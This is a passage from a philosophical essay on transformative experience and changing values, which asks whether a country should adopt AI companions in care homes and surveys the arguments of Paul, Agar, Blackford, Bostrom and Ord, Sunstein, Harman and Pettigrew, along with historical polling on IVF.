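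Sarah Moss, a philosopher who works on probability and knowledge, disputes the 0.7. In the encyclopedia's example, 50% of people who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain, say so. A woman who plans to decline one does not have a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous, and a woman who hasn't decided cannot know that she does. To know a probability about herself, she would have to rule out belonging to a group with a different rate. A country could face the same problem. If the survey came mostly from places with understaffed care homes, the chance of a rating of 80 in a well-staffed country might be 0.4, and the expected value of adopting would then be 38.

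Those who see this as ordinary uncertainty answer that doctors and insurers face the same problem every day. Dougherty and colleagues call it a problem of sparse or messy evidence, unrelated to transformation. They seem right that transformative cases differ from ordinary ones only in degree. But the difference can be large, because someone who has not been through a transformative experience may be unable to tell which of her traits will matter. Early adopters of a technology also cannot report effects that appear only when most people have adopted it.

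### Choosing by other people's reports

To illustrate an inauthentic choice based on other people's reports, Paul describes Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one simply because the evidence shows that childless people do better. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd in it. They think Sally has changed her mind about what would satisfy her and is still trying to satisfy her own preferences. They suspect that Paul conflates two meanings of a "first-personal" choice, one in which a person imagines an outcome from the inside and one in which she aims at what she herself wants. Only the second seems to matter for authenticity, and a person can choose that way while taking advice.

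The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul saying that a decision to have a child can be rational, and that she objects only to making it by imagination. Villiger explains that she also allows an exception when people can learn from science, with very high accuracy, how good or bad a transformative outcome will be. They can then act on that knowledge rationally and authentically, as they do when they refuse heroin. A survey that splits 70 to 30 falls far short of that standard.

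Authenticity matters less in a vote than in family planning, though, because the voter is deciding mostly about other people's lives with companions. Paul accepts that it can be right, when a choice has moral stakes, to decide without considering what the outcome would be like for oneself. A voter who read the survey of residents would be on firmer ground than one who ignored their reports and went by how she imagined she would feel in their place.

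### When the treatment changes the people treated

A well-known weakness of surveys is that early adopters may have liked the idea from the start. Social scientists address this with randomised trials, which assign the treatment by chance. The treated and control groups are then alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. They have to work with averages because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

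Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* (2018) that randomisation does not help when the treatment is transformative. They imagine psychologists who randomly divide undergraduates into two groups and have a vampire bite everyone in one of them. Few students wanted to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, all the bitten students are delighted and none would go back, while the control group feels as it did before. The bite replaced the students' wishes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it satisfied a wish they had always had without noticing. Paul and Healy compare this to a trial in which an assistant pushes the subjects out of a side door and brings in a different group to answer the final questions.

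In the story, the bite replaces people's preferences by stipulation, but in a real trial nobody knows in advance whether the treatment will do this. The second example is a trial in which randomly chosen students take an introductory economics course, and many come out more selfish. Researchers have studied whether economics really has this effect. The course might have made the students selfish or freed them to act on preferences they already had, and the difference between the groups would be the same either way. Sorting students by selfishness before the course gives finer averages but doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking the students doesn't either, since an indoctrinated student and an enlightened one might both say the course had taught them to think.

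Suppose the country puts companions into 100 care homes chosen at random, and residents there become more content than residents elsewhere. The companions may have given them the prompt help they already wanted, or may have led them to care less about human company. The trial would give the same result in both cases, but residents would clearly be better off by the standards they held before the trial only in the first case.

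Paul and Healy go further and say that the control group stops being a proper match for the treated group. That is too strong for some purposes, because the homes without companions still indicate how residents would have answered if no companions had come. The trial therefore measures the effect on residents' answers, but it cannot measure how much the companions benefited residents as judged by the values they had when they entered the trial. Paul and Healy themselves present the problem as a reason to develop new methods, and compare this to how researchers learned to work with averages.

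### One set of evidence, three answers

Suppose the surveys are flawless and the 0.7 applies exactly to this country. The sum above scored adopting at 59 by the values of people who have lived with companions, and staying at 60 by the values of people who have not. The country could instead apply one set of values to both options. In the earlier table, adopting scored 30 by present values, and staying scored 20 by the values people would hold after adoption.

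| Values used | Staying | Adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the people living each life | 60 | 59 | Stay, narrowly |
| Present values | 60 | 30 | Stay |
| Values after adoption | 20 | 59 | Adopt |

The last row assumes that people who end up disliking companions would also score the old arrangements at 20. If they scored them at 60 instead, staying would average 32, and adopting would still have a much higher average.

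Better surveys could change the 59, and might one day replace the 20 with a measured figure, but they could not settle which row the country should use. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, likewise separate predicting an outcome's value from deciding which preferences should count. Those who see only ordinary uncertainty here disagree about which row is right. According to Villiger, Yoaav Isaacs holds that standard decision theory uses only a person's current preferences, which points to the middle row. Dougherty and colleagues recommend the mystery box because customers are glad afterwards, which gives weight to how people will judge the outcome after experiencing it. They class changing preferences among the familiar problems of decision theory, though that does not mean the problem has been solved.

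Zimmerman and Ullman also ran experiments in which nothing was uncertain. They asked people online to imagine choosing between five minutes of petting a puppy and five minutes of mildly painful electric shocks. Before choosing, participants could press a button that would make them enjoy the shocks more than the puppy until the five minutes were up. Of the 64 whose answers the researchers counted, 31 said they would press it. In another group, 71% said they would press a button that only made the puppy more enjoyable. The samples were small, the buttons were imaginary, and some people may dislike having their preferences tampered with. But participants divided almost evenly over the first button even though they knew exactly what they would feel and prefer after pressing it.

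## The view that present values should decide

The simplest way to settle the vote on AI companions is to judge both options by the values voters hold now. Staying scores 60 and adopting scores 30, so the country declines. Voters may know that people who had lived with companions would score adopting at 80, but on this view that gives them a reason to adopt only if they already care what those people would think.

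Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, finds it plausible that people can only decide by their present values. He is writing about human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's physical and mental capacities, but his reasoning applies more generally. People can act only on values they hold, and nobody yet holds the values that a technology will give them. He also considers whether people could be obliged to pursue a goal regardless of what they care about. His example is a 2014 manifesto by Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" and treats human happiness as a means to that end. Blackford doubts that such an obligation makes sense, though philosophers who believe in objective values disagree with him.

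This argument has limited force because everyone acts on present values when making a choice. Even a voter who defers to people who have lived with a technology does so because she now thinks that people should defer to them. The view differs from its rivals only if it includes the further claim that later values count exactly to the extent that present people care about them.

### Pod people

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes that claim in his case against radical enhancement. He accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings. He rejects enhancement that takes them far beyond those levels, such as giving them a body that could run a marathon in fifteen minutes or live for a thousand years. He objects that this would be a transformative change, which he defines in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013) as a change in someone's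 mental or physical state that warrants a significant change in how they evaluate their experiences, beliefs or achievements. This definition is close to Paul's idea of personal transformation.

Agar's illustration is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose love, ambition and faith, and are pleased to be rid of them. They cooperate better than human beings, and their strongest desire is to convert everyone else. According to Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar holds that being a pod person is not objectively bad, because pod people are satisfied with their lives, but that it would be a mistake for a human being to become one, even knowing that they would be glad of it afterwards. In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) applies this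 even to someone convinced that life as a pod alien would be full of very positive experiences.

Agar thinks a person who is enhanced too much would lose some of what he calls internal goods, which belong to an activity itself, unlike prize money or glory. Someone with a chip in their brain might beat any unenhanced player at chess, but they would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years, as the champion Garry Kasparov did. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) argues that too much enhancement also threatens relationships, which gives almost all human beings a compelling reason to reject it.

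Growing up looks like a counterexample, since it changes what children care about, and parents are right to overrule a child's present wishes for the sake of the future adult. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, replies that responsible parents stop an eight-year-old from marrying because the adult will be better informed and because most children want to grow up. An adult who doesn't expect to be radically enhanced has no such future self to consider, so he can reject an imagined superior mind's judgment that his marriage or his love of Jane Austen is worthless.

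Agar concedes, however, that adults who do expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by the information their enhanced selves will have. If the same holds for societies, a country that believed AI companions were inevitable should already be planning by the judgment of the people who will live with them. A company could then weaken the authority of present values in a vote just by persuading voters that its product was coming anyway.

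### Keeping what people already value

Davies connects Agar's argument with the conservatism of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. On this view, it would be wrong to smash a beautiful statue just to make a slightly more beautiful one from the pieces. A person who cherishes the statue cares about that particular object and its history, as well as the amount of beauty in the world. But Cohen thought a large enough gain could justify the loss.

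Not everyone will feel this about statues. Davies thinks friendship is a more convincing case, because someone who dropped their friends whenever better ones came along would not understand what friendship is. Similarly, Job's ten children die and he later has ten more, but few parents would say that this made up for his loss.

Cohen's conservatism requires more than judging by present values. In the earlier example, a voter with unchanged values gave a score of 76 to a care home where a companion took the night calls so that the nurses had time to talk, and 62 to the understaffed home. A voter who only wanted the highest score would choose the companion. A follower of Cohen might hesitate, because the residents would be giving up a way of life with a history that they cherish. When the scores are 60 and 30, neither voter has difficulty choosing.

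Agar ties his argument to values that human beings share as a species. Davies thinks this is unnecessary, because what counts is how much a value matters to the person who holds it. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are no less human than radicals, yet she has reason to resist the change, and perhaps to act now to make it hard for her older self to get what she wants. Blackford also doubts that human beings share a rich set of values, or that remaining human is one of them, since many people are frustrated by human limits. If they are right, opponents of AI companions cannot appeal to what all human beings care about, only to what these voters care about, and the voters disagree.

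Davies also finds the argument weaker than Agar supposes. Agar predicts that a couple who both had their intelligence radically enhanced would probably drift apart. Davies replies that a music lover who had outgrown Bach would presumably still love music, and her partner might too. Even where the loss is real, benefits can outweigh it. Only a very powerful enhancement would transform anyone, so the benefits are likely to be large whenever the worry applies.

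People may also change what they do without changing their attachments. A shopper may buy fewer apples when the price rises, for example, but like them as much as before. Agar once argued that people who no longer aged would be too frightened to drive to the cinema, since a fatal accident would deprive them of centuries of life. Davies doubts that they would react this way, and adds that they would still love their partners as much as before and have a strong motive to see them. Radical cognitive enhancement is more worrying because it could alter that love.

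### Openness to change

Blackford applies the problem to countries as well as individuals, but he does not conclude that states should refuse every policy that would change their citizens' standards. He argues that people's present values usually include some openness to change, even in those values themselves. Children generally want to become adults, although they sense that their priorities will be different. Someone training as a doctor may want to acquire the values that suit a doctor. This is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, which means working towards a value one does not yet fully grasp. Many citizens of liberal democracies, though not all, also value openness to new ideas.

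It is less clear how much this helps the supporters of companions. The 30 is meant to be the voters' overall judgement of adopting, so it already includes any value they place on openness or on their grandchildren being happy in their own way. If they scored only the quality of the care, they should add the rest. But openness would have to be worth more than 30 points to change the result, and voters who valued it that highly would come close to approving of pod people.

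For Blackford, the limit depends on how much the chooser can find out. Someone who wants to be a doctor or a parent can watch doctors and parents and form an idea, perhaps a naïve one, of how the role will change them. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so a person who chose enhancement would face a "doubly unknown" transformation, one that no one has ever observed. They would be more like a young American who sets off for Europe to find herself, but at much greater risk. He notes that societies are often in this position, because they have no one to imitate unless another society has gone first. A country whose neighbours had used AI companions for ten years would therefore have less reason to hesitate than the neighbours had.

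In the unprecedented cases, he recommends that societies take small steps, starting with moderate enhancement and pausing to reassess before deciding whether to go further. They should also try to make the worst possible outcome, judged by current values, as mild as they can.

### Would it have bound earlier societies?

Many values that earlier generations held now look bad. A review of Agar's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Agar may be in the same position as people who saw other changes as transformative threats to their fundamental values. Romans feared that the early Christians would let in the barbarians, white southerners in the 1960s feared that racial integration would bring chaos, and American anti-Communists thought that their opponents had been brainwashed. Blackford grants part of the point. He writes that if earlier generations had been better at predicting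 the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many reasons once given for going to war.

Deciding by present values would have tied a segregated society to segregation less tightly than it may seem. A segregationist who opposed integration because he thought it would lead to chaos was mistaken about the facts, so his wish for safety gave him no reason to oppose it. The view also does not specify whose present values should decide, and the values of Black southerners at the time favoured integration.

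In some remaining cases, a whole society would have refused a change that its descendants are glad of. Agar can accept these cases, because he is asking what it is prudent for people to choose by their own values, and a prudent choice may still be morally wrong. He can also question whether the descendants' gladness is evidence against his view. People today are glad that the old taboos weakened because they hold the values that replaced them, just as the pod people are glad that the humans fell asleep. Almost any change in values, good or bad, would produce this kind of gladness, so it doesn't refute the view. But anyone who is sure that the end of some old taboo was a real improvement, and would have been one even if nobody had come to approve of it, will need a standard that the view does not supply.

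### The reversal test

People who defend their present values may simply prefer what they are used to. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for this tendency. In a study of Californian electricity customers, 60.2% of those with a reliable supply preferred to keep their current service and price, while only 5.7% preferred a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

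Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect this bias in arguments about enhancement. Their example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence, which many people think would make the world worse. The procedure is as follows:

1. Identify the quantity that the proposal would change, in this case intelligence.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. Almost everyone who opposes raising intelligence thinks that lowering it would be bad too.
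3. If so, the critics are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, better than anything slightly above or below it. Only a few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were among them. The critics therefore have to explain why it is.
4. If they cannot, suspect that they prefer the present level because it is the present level.

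Critics of a change can sometimes explain why keeping things as they are is better. Evolution has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement, even if metric ones are better, because switching is expensive. The possible losses from a change may exceed the possible gains, or the change may be so great that the people who enjoy the benefits are no longer the same people who underwent it. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these explanations justifies keeping human intelligence at its present level.

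They also have a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent enhancement would exactly offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison begins to clear, and if nothing is done, everyone will become more intelligent than before. Putting poison back into the water to prevent this would be absurd. The result is the same as if people had taken the enhancement without ever being poisoned, so taking it then must be good as well.

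Opponents of AI companions can easily pass the simple test. Suppose that companions would cut the human company residents get from three hours a day to one. Most opponents would say that five hours would be better still, so they are not defending the present level. The test is harder to pass when it is applied to the values themselves. The voter described earlier gave human company a weight of 0.7 and prompt help 0.3. If she thinks that a society that gave company 0.5 would leave old people lonely, and that one that gave it 0.9 would leave them waiting for a nurse, she has to explain why 0.7 is right.

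She can explain this by the fact that she is judging by 0.7. She would rate the care chosen by people with a different weighting no higher than the care she would have chosen herself, and usually lower. This is not bias, because someone who started at 0.5 would find the same thing about 0.5. For the same reason, her explanation cannot show that 0.7 is a better weighting to have. Agar does not need it to, since he claims only that the change would be wrong by the values he has. Showing that a society's present values deserve to survive would take a further argument.

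The double reversal test runs into difficulty when the technology changes people's standards. Suppose an epidemic keeps visitors out of care homes for several years, companions fill the gap, and then the epidemic ends. If the residents now refuse to give the companions up, that may be because the companions have changed what they care about, and the dispute is about whether that change is good. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people would have got used to their enhancement by the time the poison cleared, and think this effect too small to matter. With companions, it could account for most of the residents' refusal. Bostrom and Ord also say that the simple test is generally less decisive for very large changes, because it is less surprising for a wide range of levels to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than they recognised, and that they missed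 a way of meeting its demand for an explanation.

### Getting there gradually

Weak transhumanism is the proposal to reach radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements over many generations. A society would get used to each enhancement before applying the next, and each generation could decide to stop. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, and his objection to radical enhancement would not apply to anyone, because no individual would go through a change large enough to cut them off from their earlier life.

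The philosopher John Danaher raised a similar question, asking Agar why the transition couldn't be gradual, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. Agar answered by comparing it to dementia. A sudden onset is more frightening, but people have good reason to prevent dementia however slowly it comes. Davies supports him with the example of a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years they grow apart, until they keep up the marriage only for the voters and see their early love as naïve. The change is gradual and neither of them regrets it, but if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. According to Davies, though, Agar speaks with some approval of slow change that leaves people able to relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens. He and the weak transhumanist disagree partly about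 whether those ties would hold.

Small steps also create a problem for anyone who judges by present values, because each step changes the values people will use to judge the next. Suppose the country holds three votes, ten years apart, instead of one. The scores are again invented.

| Proposal | Score for carrying on, by voters at the time | Score for the proposal, by voters at the time | Score for the proposal, by today's voters |
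|---|---|---|---|
| Companions answer night calls | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Companions also keep residents company by day | 65 | 68 | 48 |
| Companions replace most human carers | 71 | 75 | 30 |

All three proposals pass, and at every vote people choose correctly by the values they hold at the time. The country still ends up with the arrangement that today's voters score at 30 and would have rejected in a single vote. Blackford's pauses to take stock would not prevent this, because by then people's values would already have changed. If today's voters could foresee the whole sequence, they would have reason to refuse companions even for night calls, a use they like, unless they could stop later voters from going further.

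A weak transhumanist can reply that nobody in the sequence lost anything they still cared about. This reply is strongest for people born during the sequence. Danaher also pointed out that children born posthuman, with capacities far beyond the present human range, would have no earlier self to be cut off from. Agar agreed, and said that being posthuman is not objectively inferior. He claimed only that there is nothing wrong with preferring to have human children, whom one could get to know as a parent, and he would give up even that preference if having posthuman children were the only way to avoid an apocalypse. His argument therefore defends what present people want for their descendants, but gives those descendants no reason to wish that their ancestors had refused.

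## The view that those who have changed should judge

When a country votes by its present values, people who have never lived with AI companions judge life with them. Others think the people who will live with the result should judge. On this view, a choice was right if those people approve of it by the values they then hold, which is called retrospective endorsement. Adopting companions would easily meet this standard, since people who have lived with them score adopting at 80 and not adopting at 20.

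Supporters of this view can argue from knowledge or from authority. A resident who has had a companion for ten years knows what it is like to confide in it and depend on it, and today's voters don't. The argument from authority starts from the liberal idea that a state should not overrule competent adults about how their own lives are going, so an official should not tell contented residents that they are worse off. If living with companions makes people worse judges, the argument from knowledge fails, but the argument from authority still holds because it depends on whose lives are at stake. Its difficulty is that today's voters are also competent adults whose lives the vote will change.

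### The "as judged by themselves" test

Some lawyers and economists already use a version of the argument from authority. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, in which a government or firm steers people through small changes in how it presents their options, without forbidding anything. An employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. They wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which works out the route but leaves the destination to the driver.

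The test works well when people already know what they want. Sunstein's Edna thinks she ought to join her university's pension plan but never gets round to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her. Ted wants to stop smoking, and disturbing pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. Both would give the same verdict before and after the nudge. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some self-control problem, so cases like Ted's are probably common.

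Other people's verdicts on a nudge depend on the nudge itself. In one of Sunstein's examples, a woman is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If the default had been an expensive plan with wide cover, she would have preferred that one. Economists call such preferences endogenous, meaning that the policy produces the preferences people would use to assess it. Nudges can also replace a preference that someone already had. In another example, Jonathan liked to make phone calls while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

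The economist Robert Sugden objected that a planner who claims to serve people's hidden preferences is simply being paternalistic. Sunstein accepts the charge, since he and Thaler defend a mild paternalism. He says the test exists to limit it. If a cafeteria puts the salads at the front and its customers turn out to dislike them, the nudge fails. He is less comfortable with planners who succeed in changing what people want, and quotes the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

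Paul and Sunstein turned that discomfort into an objection in a 2019 paper. When a nudge leads to a transformative experience, people may approve of it afterwards only because it changed their values, and then their approval does little to justify it. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, nevertheless read the same paper as accepting approval after the fact, and they complain that this permits manipulation. Their example is a proposal to reduce food waste by giving diners smaller plates, which its proponents defended partly by arguing that customers were just as satisfied. Nobody had shown that the diners wanted to eat less or had been misjudging their portions. The small plates may have changed their idea of a normal helping.

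The philosopher Richard Pettigrew responded to the 2019 paper by proposing to replace the test with one that weighs earlier and later values together. In a law article, *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) return to the original test and trace it to the liberal political tradition. Treating people's own judgments as final can show them respect, and it can promote their welfare insofar as they are uniquely placed to know whether they are better off. But Paul and Sunstein find that the test gives no definite answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

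### Approval either way

The vote on companions is indeterminate in this sense. An option passes the test if the people who live with it score it above the alternative, by the values they then hold:

- Staying passes, because V-now(staying) = 60 and V-now(adopting) = 30.
- Adopting passes, because V-later(adopting) = 80 and V-later(staying) = 20.

A government that wanted companions could introduce them, wait, and then cite polls favouring its decision, while a government that didn't want them could do nothing and cite polls that favoured its decision just as strongly. Either could do this without deceiving or manipulating anyone.

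The test still rules out some choices. If people who had lived with companions scored them at 15, below the 20 they gave to staying, adopting would fail by everyone's values. But applying the test to a whole country hides disagreement. If three people in ten came to rate companions at 10, as in the earlier survey example, they could not opt out as an employee can leave a pension plan.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria may settle such cases. These criteria are based on how well people's lives go, and approval is at most one sign of that. Sunstein had already concluded in 2017 that a planner choosing between the two health-plan worlds would need some analysis of this kind. A government could measure loneliness, untreated pain and the time residents spend waiting for help.

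They admit, however, that incommensurability raises serious questions. Two goods are incommensurable when there is no common scale on which to compare them. In the earlier example, the voter comparing care homes ranked the understaffed home first when she gave most weight to company, and the home that relied on companions first once she gave most weight to help. Even with perfect measurements, the government would still have to find the right weights, and living with companions changes the weights people give to company and help.

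Measurement can settle which option is better when one does at least as well on every count and better on some. The home where a companion took only the night calls and paperwork offered as much help as the home that relied on companions, and far more company, so anyone who cares about company at all should prefer it. But it offered slightly less company than the understaffed home, so whether it is better than that home still depends on how much weight help and company are given.

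Testimony can reveal things that measurements miss, but witnesses from each side would mostly say their own life is better. Sunstein suggested looking at what informed, active choosers typically select. That could work for health plans, but the people best informed about life with companions have already been changed by it. People who remember life both before and after would be the most useful witnesses. They could describe losses that their grandchildren would never notice, though they would weigh those losses by the values they ended up with.

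### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later approve of. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a philosophy paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby could reason the same way, since she will love her child and will not wish she had waited. Almost everyone thinks this is a bad argument, but it is hard to say why, because her later gladness would be neither confused nor misinformed.

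One reply is that the girl would be glad either way, because if she waited she would love the child she had later. Harman agrees that this exposes a flaw in the reasoning, since it would support both having the baby now and waiting. It could also mean that either choice would be reasonable, but Harman denies this because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited that it would be unreasonable to have the baby now.

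Harman thinks the mistake lies in a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if people can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be no worse placed to judge, they should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so people can treat their future selves as experts if those selves will be at least as well informed. Preferences have no such fixed aim. After the birth the girl will love a particular child, which makes it reasonable for her to prefer that the child exists, even if she accepts that waiting would have been better overall. Before she conceives there is no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

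Harman applies the same reasoning to parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that allows many deaf people to hear. Some deaf adults are glad that they did not have one, because deafness has shaped who they are. Harman thinks their gladness is entirely reasonable, but not a reason to refuse an implant for a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. She also claims that being deaf is worse than hearing. She acknowledges that this claim is controversial, but her objection to treating the adults' gladness as a reason to refuse an implant doesn't depend on it.

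So gladness is a good guide when the choice really was best, in all the ways the person should care about, and she is glad for that reason. Harman was glad she had worked on the paper because doing so made things better, which is also why she was right to do it. She lists several ways gladness can fail as a guide. It may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Many personal transformations would involve that inability, which is a reason to doubt much of the approval that people give to technologies that have changed their values.

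How strongly people would approve doesn't break the tie in the vote, even if adopters score their choice at 80 and stayers score theirs at only 60. Harman imagines a mother of four who is just about coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child she would be intensely glad, whereas if she didn't she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. She still shouldn't have the child, since her gladness would be stronger because love stirs people more than prudence does, not because the choice was better. Similarly, residents who had grown fond of their companions might approve more warmly than residents of a better home without them.

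Harman treats later approval as evidence that a choice was right, not necessarily as what makes it right. Someone who relies on the argument from authority can reply that the state should defer to residents because the lives are theirs, whatever their approval is evidence of. But that reply gives the state no way to choose when residents would approve of either option. Treating approval as evidence can allow a choice between them, but only if some other standard determines which option is best.

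### Learning and adjustment

Approval is not suspect just because an experience produced it, since a good education also makes people glad they had it. The social theorist Jon Elster described a more suspect kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People with what Elster called adaptive preferences come to want less of what they can't have, usually without noticing. Residents might likewise decide that human company is overrated once there were too few carers left to provide it.

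But earlier values can be adaptive too. Before cable television reached their villages, some women in rural India told interviewers that wife-beating could be acceptable. They may have thought so because they saw no alternative, and television may have shown them other kinds of marriage. If so, and if the disputed survey results hold up, the women had adjusted their earlier view to their circumstances and changed it because they learned something. In such a case, deferring to the people who have changed seems right.

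Fabian and Dold try to separate learning from adjustment by looking at how a preference forms. Preferences they call agentic develop as people try to become who they want to be, notice how it feels, and change course. For example, someone might want to be an astronaut and enjoy a course in astrochemistry, but keep finding excuses to skip the gym. If the lack of progress depresses them, the ambition may be right and they need to train differently. If it doesn't bother them, they may be better suited to research on the ground. A preference that survives this process is fairly stable and does not depend on how someone else has arranged the options. Fabian and Dold also link such preferences to feelings of autonomy, competence and closeness to others. The woman who liked whichever health plan she was given had not gone through this process.

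On this account, a resident who tried a companion, went back to human carers for a while and then chose the companion has probably learned something, while one who stopped complaining a year after the home replaced its carers overnight may only have adjusted. A government could make the difference easier to see by keeping enough human carers for residents to go back to.

The account's weakness is its reliance on feelings, because a technology that changes what people find rewarding also changes the feelings that are supposed to guide them. Agar's pod people could well feel competent and close to one another, and an AI companion might encourage residents to approve of it.

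### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a common example of a technology that people feared and then accepted. Doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978.

Gallup polled Americans from 4 to 7 August. Its interviewers explained that a doctor had fertilised a woman's egg with her husband's sperm and put the embryo into her uterus. They said that some people opposed this as "not natural", while others favoured it because it let couples have a child "when otherwise it would be impossible", and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. The US Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*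 (1979) gives the results as 60% in favour, 27% against and 13% with no opinion. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003), a look back at the poll for Gallup, gives 28% against. In the poll, 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

The 1969 and 1978 questions were too different to show how far the birth changed people's minds. But the 60% can hardly be due to people getting used to IVF, because the first baby was less than two weeks old. Better information may have played a part, as 75% of people who could explain the procedure favoured it, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. However, education may explain both their understanding and their approval, since support was 74% among people who had been to college and 30% among those with only a grade-school education.

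A Harris survey of 1,501 American women, taken from 4 to 6 August, is more revealing about values. Only 52% approved of the procedure that had produced Louise Brown, and 24% disapproved, yet 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. A majority, 63%, wanted to prohibit it until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects. The birth of healthy babies could ease that worry without changing anyone's values, but it would not address the objections of the 47% of disapproving women who thought the procedure unnatural, or the 30% who objected on moral or religious grounds.

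*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 Australian surveys of about 1,000 people each, all of which asked whether respondents approved of the "test-tube baby method or IVF program" as a way to help infertile married couples. Approval was 77% in 1981, fell by about eight points the following year and reached 86% in 2001. Kovacs and his colleagues suggest that the fall may have come from bad publicity about matters such as discarded embryos. They think the later rise may reflect frequent discussion in the media and the growth of IVF, which by then accounted for nearly two in every hundred Australian births. The surveys did not test these explanations.

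Between 1982 and 1993, approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% to 65% and the share of undecided people fell from 25% to 5%, while disapproval stayed at 30%. Each survey questioned different people, so some individuals may have switched sides unnoticed, but the overall change looks more like undecided people forming a view than opponents changing their minds. Approval of lesbian women using donor sperm rose much more steeply, from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000. That probably reflects a change in values about families, but IVF need not have caused it.

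In 2024, Gallup found that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. SPUC, a British anti-abortion group, points out in *IVF acceptable only because public isn’t aware of human price tag* that 43% in the same poll thought it wrong to destroy embryos created by IVF. In the 1978 Harris survey, 40% of women said that doctors should not be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one. The questions differ, and the earlier survey included only women, but concern about embryos seems to have changed little while IVF became widely accepted.

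SPUC concludes that people approve of IVF because they don't know what it involves. Some people certainly don't know, and in Verasight's *Most Americans know IVF success depends on age and health*, a survey of 1,000 US adults in November 2025, 32% said they knew nothing about the procedure. If SPUC is right, much of the approval is flawed in the way Harman describes, because it rests on a mistaken picture of IVF. But some people surely know that embryos are lost and think that helping a couple have a child outweighs the loss, and the polls don't separate the two groups.

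Support for IVF has probably risen both because people learned more about it and because they got used to it. Reassurance about the babies' health would have eased early worries, and familiarity would explain the slow rise in support in Australia and the approval of people who know nothing about the procedure. There is little sign that IVF gave people new core values. In August 1978, 85% of the American women surveyed already wanted it to be available to infertile married couples. The public mostly shared the aim of IVF from the start, and needed to learn whether it was safe. IVF is therefore weak support for deferring to people whose values a technology has changed.

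## The view that earlier and later values should be weighed together

Keeping the country as it is wins by 60 to 30 on people's present values, but having companions wins by 80 to 20 on the values they would hold after adoption. A third answer is to count both sets of values and decide how much each matters. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 manuscript, published 2019) argues that a person should maximise a weighted sum of the values they hold at different times.

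Pettigrew faced this question himself when he spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, which in the end he didn't do. He explains in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023) that he preferred on balance to remain child-free. But he thought parenthood might well lead him to care less about his independence and his evenings with friends, compared with what he would gain, and so to prefer being a parent.

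### One person, many selves

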